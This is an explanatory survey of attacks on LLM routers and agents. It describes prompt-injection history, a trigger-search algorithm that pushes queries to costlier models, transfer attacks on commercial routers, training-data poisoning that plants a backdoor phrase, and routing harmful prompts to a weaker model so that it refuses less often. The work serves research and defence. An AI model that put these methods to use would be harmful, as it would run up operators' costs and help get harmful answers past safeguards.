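# Prompt injection against LLM routers and agents, and how far cleaning the input protects

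## What routers and agents do, and what prompt injection is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment at a time. An LLM router reads each incoming query and picks the model, tool or helper agent that will handle it. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as search, email or code execution. Both routers and agents process text, some of which comes from people whom neither the operator nor the user has reason to trust. Those people can add words that change a router's choice. They can also write instructions that an agent carries out, which is the best-known form of prompt injection.

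Routers are usually used to save money. In an illustrative price list for September 2026 in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026), the most capable models cost $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the smallest cost $0.20. According to the paper, most services still send every request to one fixed model, although small models do about as well on the easy requests that make up most traffic. A router sends those easy requests to a cheap, less capable model, called the weak model, and the rest to an expensive, more capable one, called the strong model. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) found that this could cut costs by more than half on public benchmarks without loss of answer quality. Several companies sell routing as a service, and OpenAI's GPT-5 includes its own router (Zhang, Xu and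 colleagues, 2026, *RerouteGuard*).

### The path of a query

Suppose an office worker asks a company assistant to find the cheapest of three removal quotes in an inbox and put the moving date in the calendar. The request arrives as a string of characters, each represented by a number in the Unicode standard, which also includes look-alike and invisible characters. The application may add its own text to the request, such as formatting rules. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, and a neural network turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The router computes a single score from the embedding. Some routers instead use a classifier that computes the score directly from the tokens. If the score reaches a threshold the operator set in advance, the router sends the request to the strong model. Otherwise, it sends the request to the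 weak one.

The chosen model receives the request along with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. This request needs tools, so the model works as an agent. It writes a call to the mail search, and an ordinary program runs the search and adds the three emails to the model's input. The model reads them and writes a call to the calendar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes agents in terms of this loop, in which the result of each step goes back to the model as further context.

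The router scored one sentence before the emails from three removal firms arrived, so a cleaning step in front of the router would not have processed them. The table shows where outside text enters and where an operator could clean it.

| Stage | Outside text that can enter | Cleaning that could go here |
|---|---|---|
| The query arrives as characters | What the user typed, and what the user pasted from elsewhere | Converting or deleting characters |
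| The router reads the query | The same text, now perhaps joined to the operator's template | Rewriting, cutting, or a detector that blocks |
| The router compares the query with stored examples | Earlier users' questions and votes | Screening the stored examples |
| The chosen model receives the query | Retrieved documents, earlier conversation, saved memory | Cleaning each addition before it joins the input |
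| A tool returns its result to the agent | Emails, web pages, code, images | Cleaning each result before the model reads it |

### How a router scores a query

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, describe a router of this kind as a scoring function S together with a threshold τ. For a query x, the rule is:

R(x) = strong model if S(x) ≥ τ; weak model if S(x) < τ

In RouteLLM, S(x) is the estimated probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. Ong and colleagues learned it mainly from about 65,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained on the questions and the winners but left out the answers, so the router estimates how hard a question is from its wording alone.

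Raising τ sends fewer queries to the strong model, which saves money but lowers the quality of the answers. To set τ, an operator runs sample traffic through S and picks the value that sends the desired share, say half, to the strong model. That value gives the desired share only for the same router and similar traffic. When Shafran and colleagues applied thresholds set on Chatbot Arena questions to multiple-choice and school-maths questions, about 98% of the queries went to the strong model. For one router that Zhang and colleagues tested, the threshold that splits traffic in half ranged from 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the set of queries.

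RouteLLM includes four routers, each of which computes S differently. Shafran et al. and Zhang et al. both targeted these four, so most measurements of attacks on routers come from them.

Similarity-weighted ranking needs no training. It embeds the query and measures its cosine similarity (how nearly two embeddings point the same way) to every stored question. Each stored question gets a weight of 10^(1+s), where s is that similarity after scaling, so a question with s = 1 counts ten times as much as one with s = 0. The router then fits the weighted votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. If the strong model's rating is ξs and the weak model's is ξw, the strong model wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(ξw − ξs)).

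Matrix factorisation comes from recommendation systems, where it predicts how much a viewer will like a film. Here the query corresponds to the viewer and the model to the film. Each model has a learned list of numbers. The router converts the query's embedding to a list of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products using learned weights. The sum, δ(M, q), estimates how well model M would answer query q. A sigmoid function converts the difference δ(strong, q) − δ(weak, q) into the score, which lies between 0 and 1.

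The BERT classifier is a fairly small text-processing network, and Ong and colleagues retrained all its weights on the preference data. The classifier condenses the query into one vector, which a final layer turns into a win probability.

The LLM scorer is Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned to produce a label instead of an answer. Its input is an instruction that contains the query. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the labels are scores from 1 to 5 for how well the weak model would do, and the win probability, S(x), is one minus the combined probability of a 4 or a 5. If the scorer gives those two labels a combined probability of 70%, S(x) is 0.3.

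*RouteJudge* (2026), an open platform for comparing routers, includes the first two designs above, routers that look up the nearest past examples, and routers that estimate a question's difficulty using statistical methods from school testing. A cascade asks the cheapest model first and tries a more expensive one only if the answer looks inadequate. In a mixture-of-experts model, "routing" instead means passing each token to a few of the model's own subnetworks.

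### Where the term prompt injection comes from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published an experiment with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The prompt asked for a translation from English to French, but the English text was an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison proposed calling this prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) compared it with SQL injection, an old flaw in database software. A careless program pastes a username directly into a database command, so if someone enters a command as their username, the database executes it. Developers using GPT-3 were similarly pasting strangers' text onto the end of their prompts. Within days a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that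 worked this way, and users made it print nonsense and reveal its instructions.

Willison may not have been the only person to coin the term "prompt injection". *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025) quotes a passage from The Economist that says Willison "and others" arrived at it independently. In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro published *Ignore Previous Prompt*, an early systematic study of the subject. They separated goal hijacking, which replaces the task in the prompt with the attacker's, from prompt leaking, which gets the model to disclose the prompt. They found that simple handwritten inputs were enough to misalign GPT-3. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists 2022 work by Branch and colleagues alongside theirs.

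All of this assumed that the attacker typed to the model directly. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that if a model reads web pages or emails, an attacker can put instructions there and wait for someone else's model to read them. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. Bing's sidebar, which could read whatever page the user had open, picked up instructions that were invisible to the user. They also list social media posts, imported code and images as places to put the instructions.

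Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the query, and the victim is usually the operator. In indirect injection, the text sits in material that the model reads, and the victim is usually a user who has done nothing unusual. Greshake and colleagues list a case that falls between the two, in which a user copies a passage from a website and pastes it into a chatbot without noticing the instruction inside. The text enters through the query box, but a third party wrote it. This case matters a good deal for routers, because the query is often the only thing a router reads.

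### Jailbreaking and evasion

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, a habit that Willison (2024) complained about. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the model's own safety training or filters. In a typical example, a user describes an imaginary situation in which the chatbot has no restrictions, then asks for something it would normally refuse. The user gives the instructions openly, and no one else's prompt need be involved. By Willison's test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a jailbreak, which disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, from an injection, which disguises user input as a system instruction.

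Prompt injection and jailbreaking can occur together, since an injected text may carry a jailbreak, and the literature uses the terms loosely. NIST treats jailbreaks and direct injections as overlapping kinds of "direct prompting attack", and Shafran and colleagues use "prompt injection" broadly enough to include jailbreaking. The removal quotes show why the narrower sense is useful. An email that tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger need not ask for anything a safety filter would recognise as harmful, because assistants forward mail routinely.

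Evasion is older than either and needs no language model. An attacker alters an input slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. For example, someone might modify a malicious PDF until a malware scanner labels it clean, even though the scanner follows no instructions in the file. Attacks on routers use techniques from evasion, but Shafran and colleagues point out that their aim differs. Someone attacking a router may want a good answer to the original question from the expensive model at the cheap model's price, whereas someone evading a malware scanner wants a wrong output.

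### Pushing a score and giving an instruction

A classifier maps any text to a number and doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can only look for text that pushes the number across the threshold. With a language model, an attacker can write instructions in ordinary words, and the model may follow them.

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether routers follow instructions. They began each query with a sentence asking the router to treat it as complex, and tried four wordings, two of their own and one each from the chatbots Gemini and GPT-4o. With the matrix-factorisation router, no wording moved any query from the weak model to the strong one on any of three benchmarks. On the school-maths problems, every wording sent all the queries originally bound for the strong model to the weak one. With the BERT classifier, the effect depended on the phrasing. Gemini's sentence moved 98% of the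 maths problems bound for the weak model to the strong one, whereas GPT-4o's moved none of them and sent 95% of those bound for the strong model to the weak one. Both sentences made the same request, so the request itself cannot explain the difference. All four wordings succeeded with the similarity-weighted router on open-ended questions, but this looks like luck, because on the maths problems they moved at most 6% of the queries bound for the weak model to the strong one.

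This distinction is hardest to apply to the LLM scorer, because it is a language model and reads the query inside an instruction. Even so, it did not follow injected instructions reliably. The four sentences moved 19% to 55% of weak-bound queries up on the open-ended questions but only 2% to 9% on the maths problems, where none of them sent a larger share up than down. Training the model to output only a label may have made it much less likely to follow instructions in a query, though the experiment was not designed to test this. Triggers, which are strings that an attacker tunes against the score, work far more reliably on all four routers.

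The kind of attack that applies to a router depends on how the router is built. An operator can also build one by prompting a general-purpose chatbot to name the right model or tool, and an attacker can then give it instructions as they would any chatbot. Researchers have also tuned strings to attack language models, so these models are exposed to both kinds of attack.

### What an operator can do to the text first

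Sanitising means changing a text to remove hostile content before a model, embedding or classifier processes it. The mildest form is normalisation, which leaves the wording unchanged. It converts characters to a standard form, for instance a full-width letter to an ordinary one, or deletes invisible characters.

Other sanitising methods change the wording. A second language model can paraphrase the whole query, which should remove odd strings, or a program can find the suspect passage and delete it.

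A detector labels text hostile or harmless without changing it, and the operator decides how to act on the label. The operator can simply refuse flagged queries, or send them all to the weak model, an option Shafran and colleagues mention. RerouteGuard, a detector built by Zhang and colleagues, runs before the router. It pairs each new query with a few known normal ones, judges whether the two queries in each pair belong to the same class, and takes a majority vote.

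An operator who sanitises the input must also decide whether the chosen model receives the cleaned text or the original. If the router scores a cleaned copy but the model receives the original, a bad paraphrase can do no worse than make the router choose the wrong model, but any instruction hidden in the original still reaches a model that can follow it. If the model receives the cleaned copy too, it gets none of the text that cleaning removed, including any part of the user's question.

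## How added text changes a router's choice of model

The operator of a router usually has a rule in mind about how often the strong model should run. For a router set to split its traffic in half, the rule is:

queries sent to the strong model ÷ all queries ≤ 0.5

Shafran and colleagues borrow the networking term "control plane" for any system that decides which language models run on a query. They say a control plane has integrity if hostile queries cannot make it break its operator's rule. The rule can be broken even when the models do nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues call such attacks covert because the attacker interferes with the choice of model instead of trying to manipulate the answer directly.

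An attacker who only wants to run up the operator's bill can use any text that the router sends to the strong model, because the answers don't matter. Another attacker may want the strong model's answers at the weak model's price. Suppose the strong model's provider charges 3 cents per query, while an application charges 1 cent and makes a profit because its router sends most queries to a cheap model. A customer who can get every query sent to the strong model saves 2 cents each time, at the application's expense. This customer still wants good answers, so the added text has to change the router's score without making the answer worse.

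### Searching for a trigger

The attack puts a trigger, a fixed string of ten tokens, in front of the query. Shafran and colleagues call it a "confounder gadget". If c is the trigger, x is the query and c‖x is the two joined together, the attacker wants a c that makes the score S(c‖x) as high as possible. A program finds one by trial and error:

1. Fill all ten positions with the same token, an exclamation mark.
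2. Pick one position at random.
3. Draw 32 random tokens from the vocabulary and try each of them in that position.
4. Compute the router's score for all 32 versions and for the current one, and keep the version with the highest score.
5. Go back to step 2. Stop after 100 rounds, or once 25 rounds in a row have brought no improvement.

The added text looks like scrambled fragments of code and several languages, so it stands out to a filter that measures how surprising a text is. The search took 58 rounds on average, or nearly 1,900 scorings. On one graphics processor, this took about 31 minutes for the similarity-weighted router and under ten minutes for each of the others. The program needs only the router's scores, not its internal weights, but in practice an attacker needs a copy of some router to compute so many scores.

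Running this search again for every query would be slow. An attacker can instead run it once with no query, to find a trigger that maximises S(c), and then put that trigger in front of every query. For some routers, many queries brought the combined score below the trigger's own. The attack still works if the combined score clears the threshold, so a trigger that scores very high by itself can work even when the query lowers the score a lot.

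In an invented example, the threshold is 0.30 and the trigger is a string of three tokens that starts with a score of 0.10. The program picks the middle position, tries four tokens there, which give scores of 0.08, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.10, and keeps the one that gave 0.19. It then picks the last position, where the best of four new tokens raises the score to 0.34. No token it tries in the first position beats 0.34, so the string doesn't change. After a few dozen such rounds, the trigger scores 0.70, and the attacker adds it to four queries.

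| Query | Score alone | Goes to | Score with trigger | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 0.08 | Weak | 0.27 | Weak |
| Convert 3 miles to kilometres | 0.17 | Weak | 0.41 | Strong |
| Suggest a name for a bakery | 0.24 | Weak | 0.46 | Strong |
| Compare these two pension plans | 0.52 | Strong | 0.58 | Strong |

Every combined score is below 0.70, but every query scores higher than it did alone. The upgrade rate is the share of queries that would have gone to the weak model but go to the strong one when the trigger is added, which here is two out of three. The question about Peru had such a low initial score that the trigger could not raise it above the threshold. The pension query was already going to the strong model and still goes there with the trigger, so the attacker never has to guess which queries need the trigger.

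### Results when the attacker has a copy of the router

Shafran and colleagues ran this attack on the four RouteLLM routers. They made ten triggers for each router and tested them on 72 open-ended questions, 100 multiple-choice questions and 100 school-maths problems. They set the threshold for each combination of router and benchmark so that about half of ordinary queries would go to the strong model. On the multiple-choice and maths questions, they put a formatting instruction before the trigger, as might happen in an application where the attacker controls only part of the prompt. To save money, they mostly used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the "strong" one. This doesn't affect the upgrade rates, because the router scores the query before either model runs.

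| Router | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLM scorer | 73% | 95% | 94% |

These are average upgrade rates. Even in the weakest case, the LLM scorer on open-ended questions, the share of all queries going to the strong model rose from 57% to 88%. No query moved from the strong model to the weaker one.

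Part of the effect comes from adding any strange text, even if it isn't tuned. Ten random tokens produced upgrade rates between 6% and 68% in eleven of the twelve combinations, and 97% in the twelfth, the similarity-weighted router on open-ended questions. That router's scores rose very little during the search, yet the attack still worked, so most of its scores for these questions must lie close to the threshold, where a small increase is enough. In the other combinations, tuning made a large difference. For instance, the BERT classifier upgraded only 14% of multiple-choice questions with random tokens but all of them with tuned ones.

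Placing the trigger after the question instead of before it gave similar results. Drawing candidate tokens according to how often they occur in ordinary English made the triggers look more natural but work less well. For matrix factorisation on multiple-choice questions, the upgrade rate fell from 78% to 41%. When triggers were five tokens long, the search could not change the scores enough to make progress. With ten tokens, the average upgrade rate over all routers and benchmarks was 94%, and with fifty it was 98%.

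Running the same search for the lowest score instead of the highest produces triggers that send queries to the weak model. On the matrix-factorisation router, these triggers redirected 67% to 78% of the queries originally bound for the strong model. They failed on the LLM scorer, where they moved at most 5% of strong-bound queries to the weak model and sent 21% to 55% of weak-bound queries to the strong one. Random tokens also raised that router's scores on many queries, so it seems to treat almost any odd text as difficult.

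### Why asking the router mostly fails

Ten meaningless tokens can do this, but a clear request usually fails. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the four sentences that asked the router to treat a query as complex. "Up" is the upgrade rate, and "down" is the share of queries bound for the strong model that the sentence sent to the weak model instead.

| Router | Open-ended: up / down | Multiple choice: up / down | School maths: up / down |
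|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100% / 0% | 28–54% / 0% | 4–6% / 46–77% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0% / 31–60% | 0% / 51–66% | 0% / 100% |
| BERT classifier | 33–100% / 0–8% | 0–100% / 0–66% | 0–98% / 0–95% |
| LLM scorer | 19–55% / 0–7% | 0–26% / 21–42% | 2–9% / 9–43% |

The added sentences moved many queries, in a direction that depended on the router and the type of question. This suggests that the routers were neither ignoring the sentences, which should have left both figures close to zero, nor following the request, which should have left the "down" figures close to zero everywhere.

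The likely explanation is that each added sentence, like a trigger, pulls all scores towards its own level, which has little to do with what the sentence asks for. Whether this changes the router's choice depends on the threshold. Nearly all the multiple-choice and maths questions had cleared the threshold set on Chatbot Arena traffic, so their thresholds were set higher than those for the open-ended questions. A sentence that pulls scores to a middling level would then lift open-ended questions above their low threshold and pull maths problems below their high one. The similarity-weighted router's results on these two benchmarks fit this explanation well.

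For the matrix factorisation router, the level must lie below all three thresholds. The router's learned weights evidently give a low score to short English sentences of this kind, whatever they ask for, so plain requests push it towards the weaker model. Other added text can push it towards the stronger one. Tuned triggers sent 78% to 100% of queries to the stronger model, and even random tokens sent 34% of the maths problems there.

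On the BERT classifier, Gemini's wording must pull scores to a level above every threshold, because on all three benchmarks it sent nearly all queries bound for the weak model to the strong one. It therefore worked as a trigger without any tuning. GPT-4o's wording probably did much worse there because the classifier learned which word patterns go with a win for the strong model, and two sentences with the same meaning can contain different patterns. Shafran and colleagues reported how many queries moved but not their scores, so this explanation is an inference. It does fit all four routers, including the LLM scorer, where the same wordings mostly sent open-ended questions to the strong model and maths problems to the weak one.

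An attacker with no copy of the router could try a handful of phrasings and might find one that works. But the attacker would have to check the results, because a phrase that works on one router can backfire on another.

### Attacking a router without a copy of it

Companies that sell routing do not publish their scoring functions, but an attacker can tune a trigger on another router, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Shafran and colleagues tried every pairing of their four routers, with no contact between attacker and target before the attack. The average upgrade rate was 70%, compared with 94% when the attacker had access to the target. It was 73% on the maths problems and 57% on the multiple-choice questions, where individual pairings varied widely. Triggers tuned on matrix factorisation upgraded 82% of queries on the similarity-weighted router, while triggers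 tuned on the BERT classifier upgraded only 16% on matrix factorisation. Longer triggers transferred better, averaging 81% at twenty tokens and 84% at fifty. Only about 1% of queries already bound for the strong model were downgraded.

All four routers were trained on the same votes, so they are more alike than an attacker's router and a company's would be. Tests on commercial services in late 2024 are better evidence on this point. These tests used the 40 existing triggers and the 72 open-ended questions.

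Unify let customers set how much weight its router gave to quality and to cost. With weights that sent 49% of ordinary queries to GPT-4o and the rest to the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B, the triggers achieved upgrade rates of 79% to 91%, depending on which router they came from, and moved no queries from GPT-4o to Mixtral. The cost of answering all 72 questions rose from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23, about 1.7 times as much.

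NotDiamond was more resistant. Given the same two models, it already sent 82% of ordinary queries to the strong one, and the triggers moved only 15% to 21% of the rest. When the strong model was OpenAI's o1-mini, 46% of queries went to the weak model, but the triggers still moved only 13% to 16% of those to o1-mini, and they moved 3% to 6% of the queries bound for o1-mini to the weak model. This suggests that the resistance in the first test was not just due to the remaining queries being the easiest and so the hardest to shift. NotDiamond does not publish how its router works, so the reason for its resistance is unknown.

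OpenRouter's automatic mode chose among three models and sent 96% of ordinary queries to the cheapest, Llama 3 70B. Each trigger moved either all of those queries to GPT-4o or none of them. Nine of the 40 triggers worked, and they raised the bill from $0.03 to $0.25. None of the ten triggers tuned on the BERT classifier had any effect. An attacker needs only one working trigger and can find it with a few cheap trials.

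### Triggers made of ordinary sentences

A trigger can be ordinary, readable text. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that the queries routers most confidently sent to the strong model tended to be long and to follow a template, with an opening that announced an instruction or a definition before the actual task. They scored a set of queries with several routers of their own and averaged the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate routers. They then gave the highest-scoring queries to GPT-4o and asked it to extract openings that kept the structure of these queries but none of their subject matter. The resulting phrases announce an analysis, a change of format or a step-by-step procedure, and are generic enough for an attacker to put in front of any simple question.

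The scoring function responds to how closely a query resembles high-scoring queries. A template copied from those queries adds that resemblance, whereas a sentence saying that the query is complex only describes difficulty.

With a readable opening added, the similarity-weighted router sent 30% of easy queries to the strong model, the matrix factorisation router 37% and the LLM scorer 69%. With a scrambled trigger tuned directly on it, the LLM scorer sent 77%. These percentages include any queries that would have gone to the strong model anyway, so they overstate the effect by an unknown amount. The change in average score is a better guide. The readable openings raised it by 15 percentage points on the similarity-weighted router, 24 on matrix factorisation and 40 on the LLM scorer, which was again the easiest to influence with text that looks like a demanding task.

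### Tuning on an imitation of the target

The attacks so far need either the target router's scores or a trigger developed elsewhere that happens to transfer. Commercial routers usually reveal the name of the model that answered, because customers want to check their bills. In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built an attack called R2A that uses only that name.

The attacker first sends the target 120 ordinary queries and records which model answers each. On OpenRouter this cost $0.98. The attacker then trains a surrogate to make the same choices. It combines several existing open-source routers, which work in different ways, with one small new router:

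prediction = softmax(α₀z₀ + α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ)

Each z is a list of scores that one router gives to the candidate models, with z₀ coming from the new router. The α's are weights that add up to 1, and the softmax function turns the combined scores into probabilities. If the target works much like one of the open-source routers, training can give that router most of the weight after a few examples. If the target resembles none of them, the new router has to learn the target's behaviour from scratch, so the researchers kept the new router small. Its input is an embedding of 384 numbers, and mapping these directly to a pool of 50 models would take 384 × 50 = 19,200 learned values, far too many for 120 examples. The new router first condenses the embedding to 16 numbers, which reduces the total to 16 × (384 + 50) = 6,944.

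The attacker then tunes a suffix of up to 30 tokens on the surrogate. Unlike the random search, this method uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would change the result. The program lists the 256 most promising tokens for every position, builds 64 variants by swapping in tokens from these lists, and keeps the best one. It starts with a single query and adds another only when the suffix works on all the queries so far, which pushes the search towards a suffix that works in general.

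Gradients from different routers can differ greatly in size, so the program rescales them to a common range to keep one router from dominating the search. Without this step, the share of queries reaching the strong model on the matrix factorisation router dropped from 95% to 49%, about the same as with no suffix. Without the small new router, the share on a router called RouterDC fell from 83% to 30%, well below its normal level, so a suffix tuned on a poor imitation can work against the attacker.

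Tang and colleagues tested R2A on seven open routers and on OpenRouter, each time removing the target router from the surrogate. They measured the share of all queries that went to the more expensive group of models, so the other figures below have to be read alongside the first column. Each figure is an average over six sets of questions, three of which were not used in tuning.

| Target | No added text | "Let's think step by step" | Readable opening (Lin and colleagues) | Transferred trigger (Shafran and colleagues) | R2A |
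|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 24% | 36% | 64% | – | 77% |
| BERT classifier | 40% | 52% | 53% | 77% | 89% |
| Matrix factorisation | 56% | 54% | 64% | 88% | 95% |
| LLM scorer | 62% | 63% | 80% | – | 81% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 65% | 60% | 63% | 87% |
| P2L | 67% | 74% | 66% | 59% | 74% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 79% | 91% | 87% | 94% |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 42% | 42% | 44% | 74% |

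R2A came first or joint first everywhere, but sometimes by a tiny margin. On P2L, which uses a seven-billion-parameter language model to rank a long list of candidates for each prompt, it did no better than the stock phrase "Let's think step by step". R2A helped on multiple-choice and maths questions, but hardly at all on short factual questions, where the share rose from 16% to 18%. The older triggers made matters worse for the attacker on P2L. On the LLM scorer, R2A used 120 queries and a long optimisation, yet did only one percentage point better than a readable opening that anyone could copy. "Expensive" means little for RouterDC, because every model in both groups has seven or eight billion parameters.

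The comparison also somewhat favours R2A, because it could learn from 120 of the target router's decisions, while the transferred triggers came from a single router and were made without any contact with the target. The extra effort is easiest to justify on GraphRouter, where R2A raised its share by 23 points and no other method in the table raised it by more than one.

On OpenRouter the average gain was large but uneven. The share rose from 12% to 89% on multiple-choice questions, but only from 57% to 61% on a set of difficult real-world requests. On the maths problems the normal share was 37%, with a standard deviation of 53 points over three runs, so OpenRouter must have routed the same kind of question very differently from one run to the next. The gain on maths is therefore uncertain.

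GPT-5's automatic mode does not reveal whether it has used the quick model or the slower "thinking" one, so Tang and colleagues added the suffix tuned on OpenRouter to 50 questions and looked for indirect signs. A language model acting as judge preferred the answer to the altered question 64% of the time. If that means 32 wins out of 50, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifteen. Tang and colleagues also trained a simple word-count classifier to tell thinking-mode answers from quick ones. Its average score was 0.87 for known thinking answers and 0.23 for known quick ones. For automatic mode, the average rose from 0.41 to 0.69 with the suffix. For one question, about the pressure of carbon dioxide, the displayed thinking time went from zero to 51 seconds.

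These signs point towards rerouting, but the suffix may have changed the answers in other ways. It contains recognisable words that suggest a decoding puzzle, which might affect the style of either model's answers. To show that suffixes do not damage answers, the researchers added two others to maths problems on a fixed GPT-4, where no rerouting could occur. Accuracy was unchanged with one and rose from 82% to 88% with the other, so a suffix might improve answers without any change of model.

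### Planting a trigger in the training data

An attacker who can influence a router's training does not have to search for a trigger. RouteLLM learned from public votes on Chatbot Arena, and Lin and colleagues tested what would happen if some of those votes were dishonest. They took the 10% of training questions on which the strong model had the smallest advantage, made copies with a meaningless three-word phrase in front, and labelled the copies as wins for the strong model. They kept the originals, so only the phrase distinguished a "hard" question from an "easy" one. A router trained on this data should have a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until someone uses the phrase.

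After training on the poisoned data, the matrix-factorisation router sent 86% of test queries with the phrase added to the strong model, and the LLM scorer sent 98%. When the poisoned questions were chosen at random, the figures were 78% and 92%. The phrase had barely affected either router's accuracy before poisoning, so the result comes from the planted examples rather than the oddness of the phrase. The operator would have had little chance of noticing, because on ordinary queries the poisoned matrix-factorisation router lost 0.2% of its accuracy and the LLM scorer lost 4.8%.

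The added text had almost no effect on the similarity-weighted router. The phrase moved no queries to a different model, and a longer one of 25 tokens moved 1.3%. This router has no trained weights that could store a link between the phrase and a result. It uses all the stored votes for every query, and even a perfect match counts only ten times as much as a question with a similarity of zero. Adding three words also changes a query's embedding only slightly, so the query is not much closer to the poisoned questions than to thousands of unpoisoned ones.

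Lin and colleagues conclude that routers without training are generally the most robust. Their results support this for poisoning, but the other experiments do not support it for triggers tuned against a finished router. The similarity-weighted router, which has no training, sent at least 90% of queries to the stronger model in the tests by Shafran and colleagues, and R2A achieved its largest gain on it, from 24% to 77%.

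The poisoning experiment also assumes a lot of access, because the researchers edited a dataset directly and did not try to submit votes through the Chatbot Arena website. Ten per cent of a dataset the size of RouteLLM's would be about 6,500 votes, and an attacker voting on the website would have to recognise the stronger model from its answers, because the models are anonymous. Someone able to edit the training file itself, such as a contractor or the supplier of a ready-made dataset, would face neither obstacle.

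## What misrouted queries cost in money, quality and safety

The damage from sending a query to the wrong model depends on how much the two models differ in price, ability and how often they refuse harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues measured it for two very different models, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model they ran on their own hardware, as the weak one. They attacked the four RouteLLM routers and looked for three harms. In cost escalation, easy queries go to the strong model, which costs the operator more. In quality hijacking, hard queries go to the weak model and get worse answers. In safety bypass, harmful requests go to the weak model, which refuses less often.

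For cost and quality, they used the same three kinds of questions as Shafran and colleagues. For safety, they used 250 harmful prompts: 50 plain requests and the same 50 rewritten with each of four jailbreak methods. They set each threshold at the median score for that set of prompts, so about half the prompts went to each model before any attack.

Working alone, GPT-4o solved 58 of 100 school-maths problems and Mixtral solved 14. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the harmful prompts and Mixtral to 76%. The table shows the results when a router chose between them, with and without triggers found by the random search described earlier. Figures in brackets are the share of prompts that reached the model the attacker wanted.

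| Router | Maths score, no attack | Maths score, pushed to strong | Maths score, pushed to weak | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers, pushed to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 38.0 | 56.0 (94.8%) | 21.5 (85.4%) | 45.2% | 58.9% (72.6%) |
| Matrix factorisation | 38.0 | 57.6 (99.6%) | 15.1 (97.4%) | 42.8% | 73.4% (96.2%) |
| BERT classifier | 34.0 | 57.6 (99.3%) | 18.1 (86.9%) | 45.2% | 52.4% (61.4%) |
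| LLM scorer | 33.0 | 54.9 (92.9%) | 33.8 (50.9%) | 40.4% | 39.5% (47.8%) |

Almost everything in the table follows from how the prompts were split. If w is the share that goes to the weak model, then:

result ≈ w × (weak model's result) + (1 − w) × (strong model's result)

For the matrix-factorisation router under a downward attack, this formula gives 0.974 × 14 + 0.026 × 58 = 15.1, which matches the measured score. It comes within about two points of the other scores measured under attack, so the triggers seem to have had little effect on the answers. The formula gives 36 for a router that assigns the maths problems by coin toss, and the real routers scored between 33 and 38 without an attack. They had hardly any skill at picking the right model for these problems, so the loss came from the change in the share of problems sent to each model.

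An attack that moves every query to the strong model also raises the bill by a larger factor for operators who normally send that model less traffic. Mixtral had no charge per query, so moving from an even split to GPT-4o alone would double the cost. At the illustrative prices from Elbakoury and colleagues ($5 and $0.20 per million input tokens), an operator who splits traffic evenly pays an average of $2.60 per million tokens, and the attack raises this to $5. An operator who normally sends only a tenth of the traffic to the strong model pays $0.68, so the same attack multiplies the bill by more than seven.

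Few users want worse answers, so quality hijacking usually needs an attacker other than the user. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who intercepts queries on their way to the router and adds the trigger. That attacker could also rewrite the question or the answer, so influencing the router adds little to their power. An attacker could more plausibly put the trigger in a prompt template that users copy from a website.

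### Why queries move up more easily than down

Downward attacks mostly moved fewer than 60% of the queries they targeted, whereas upward attacks often moved more than 85%. The difference was clearest with the LLM scorer. On maths problems, triggers tuned to raise its score moved 86% of the queries bound for the weak model to the strong one, while triggers tuned to lower it moved 10% of those bound for the strong model to the weak one. The downward triggers backfired on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, as they had for Shafran and colleagues. The weak model's share of queries fell from 50% to 32.5% on multiple-choice questions and to 42.9% on open-ended ones.

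Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that added text makes a query look more complex, especially if the text contains rare words. To check this, they took about 1,100 queries that the routers consistently scored as easy and a similar number scored as hard, and recorded the LLM scorer's internal representation of each, with and without a trigger. When these representations are reduced to two dimensions, the queries with triggers form a tight cluster, closer to the hard queries than to the easy ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack had selected those triggers for producing high scores. The triggers that were meant to lower scores but raised them are better evidence, because the attack had not selected them for high scores.

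On this router, readable openings sent 30% of the maths problems meant for the strong model to the weak one, three times as many as the scrambled triggers did, and cut the score from 33 to 25.7.

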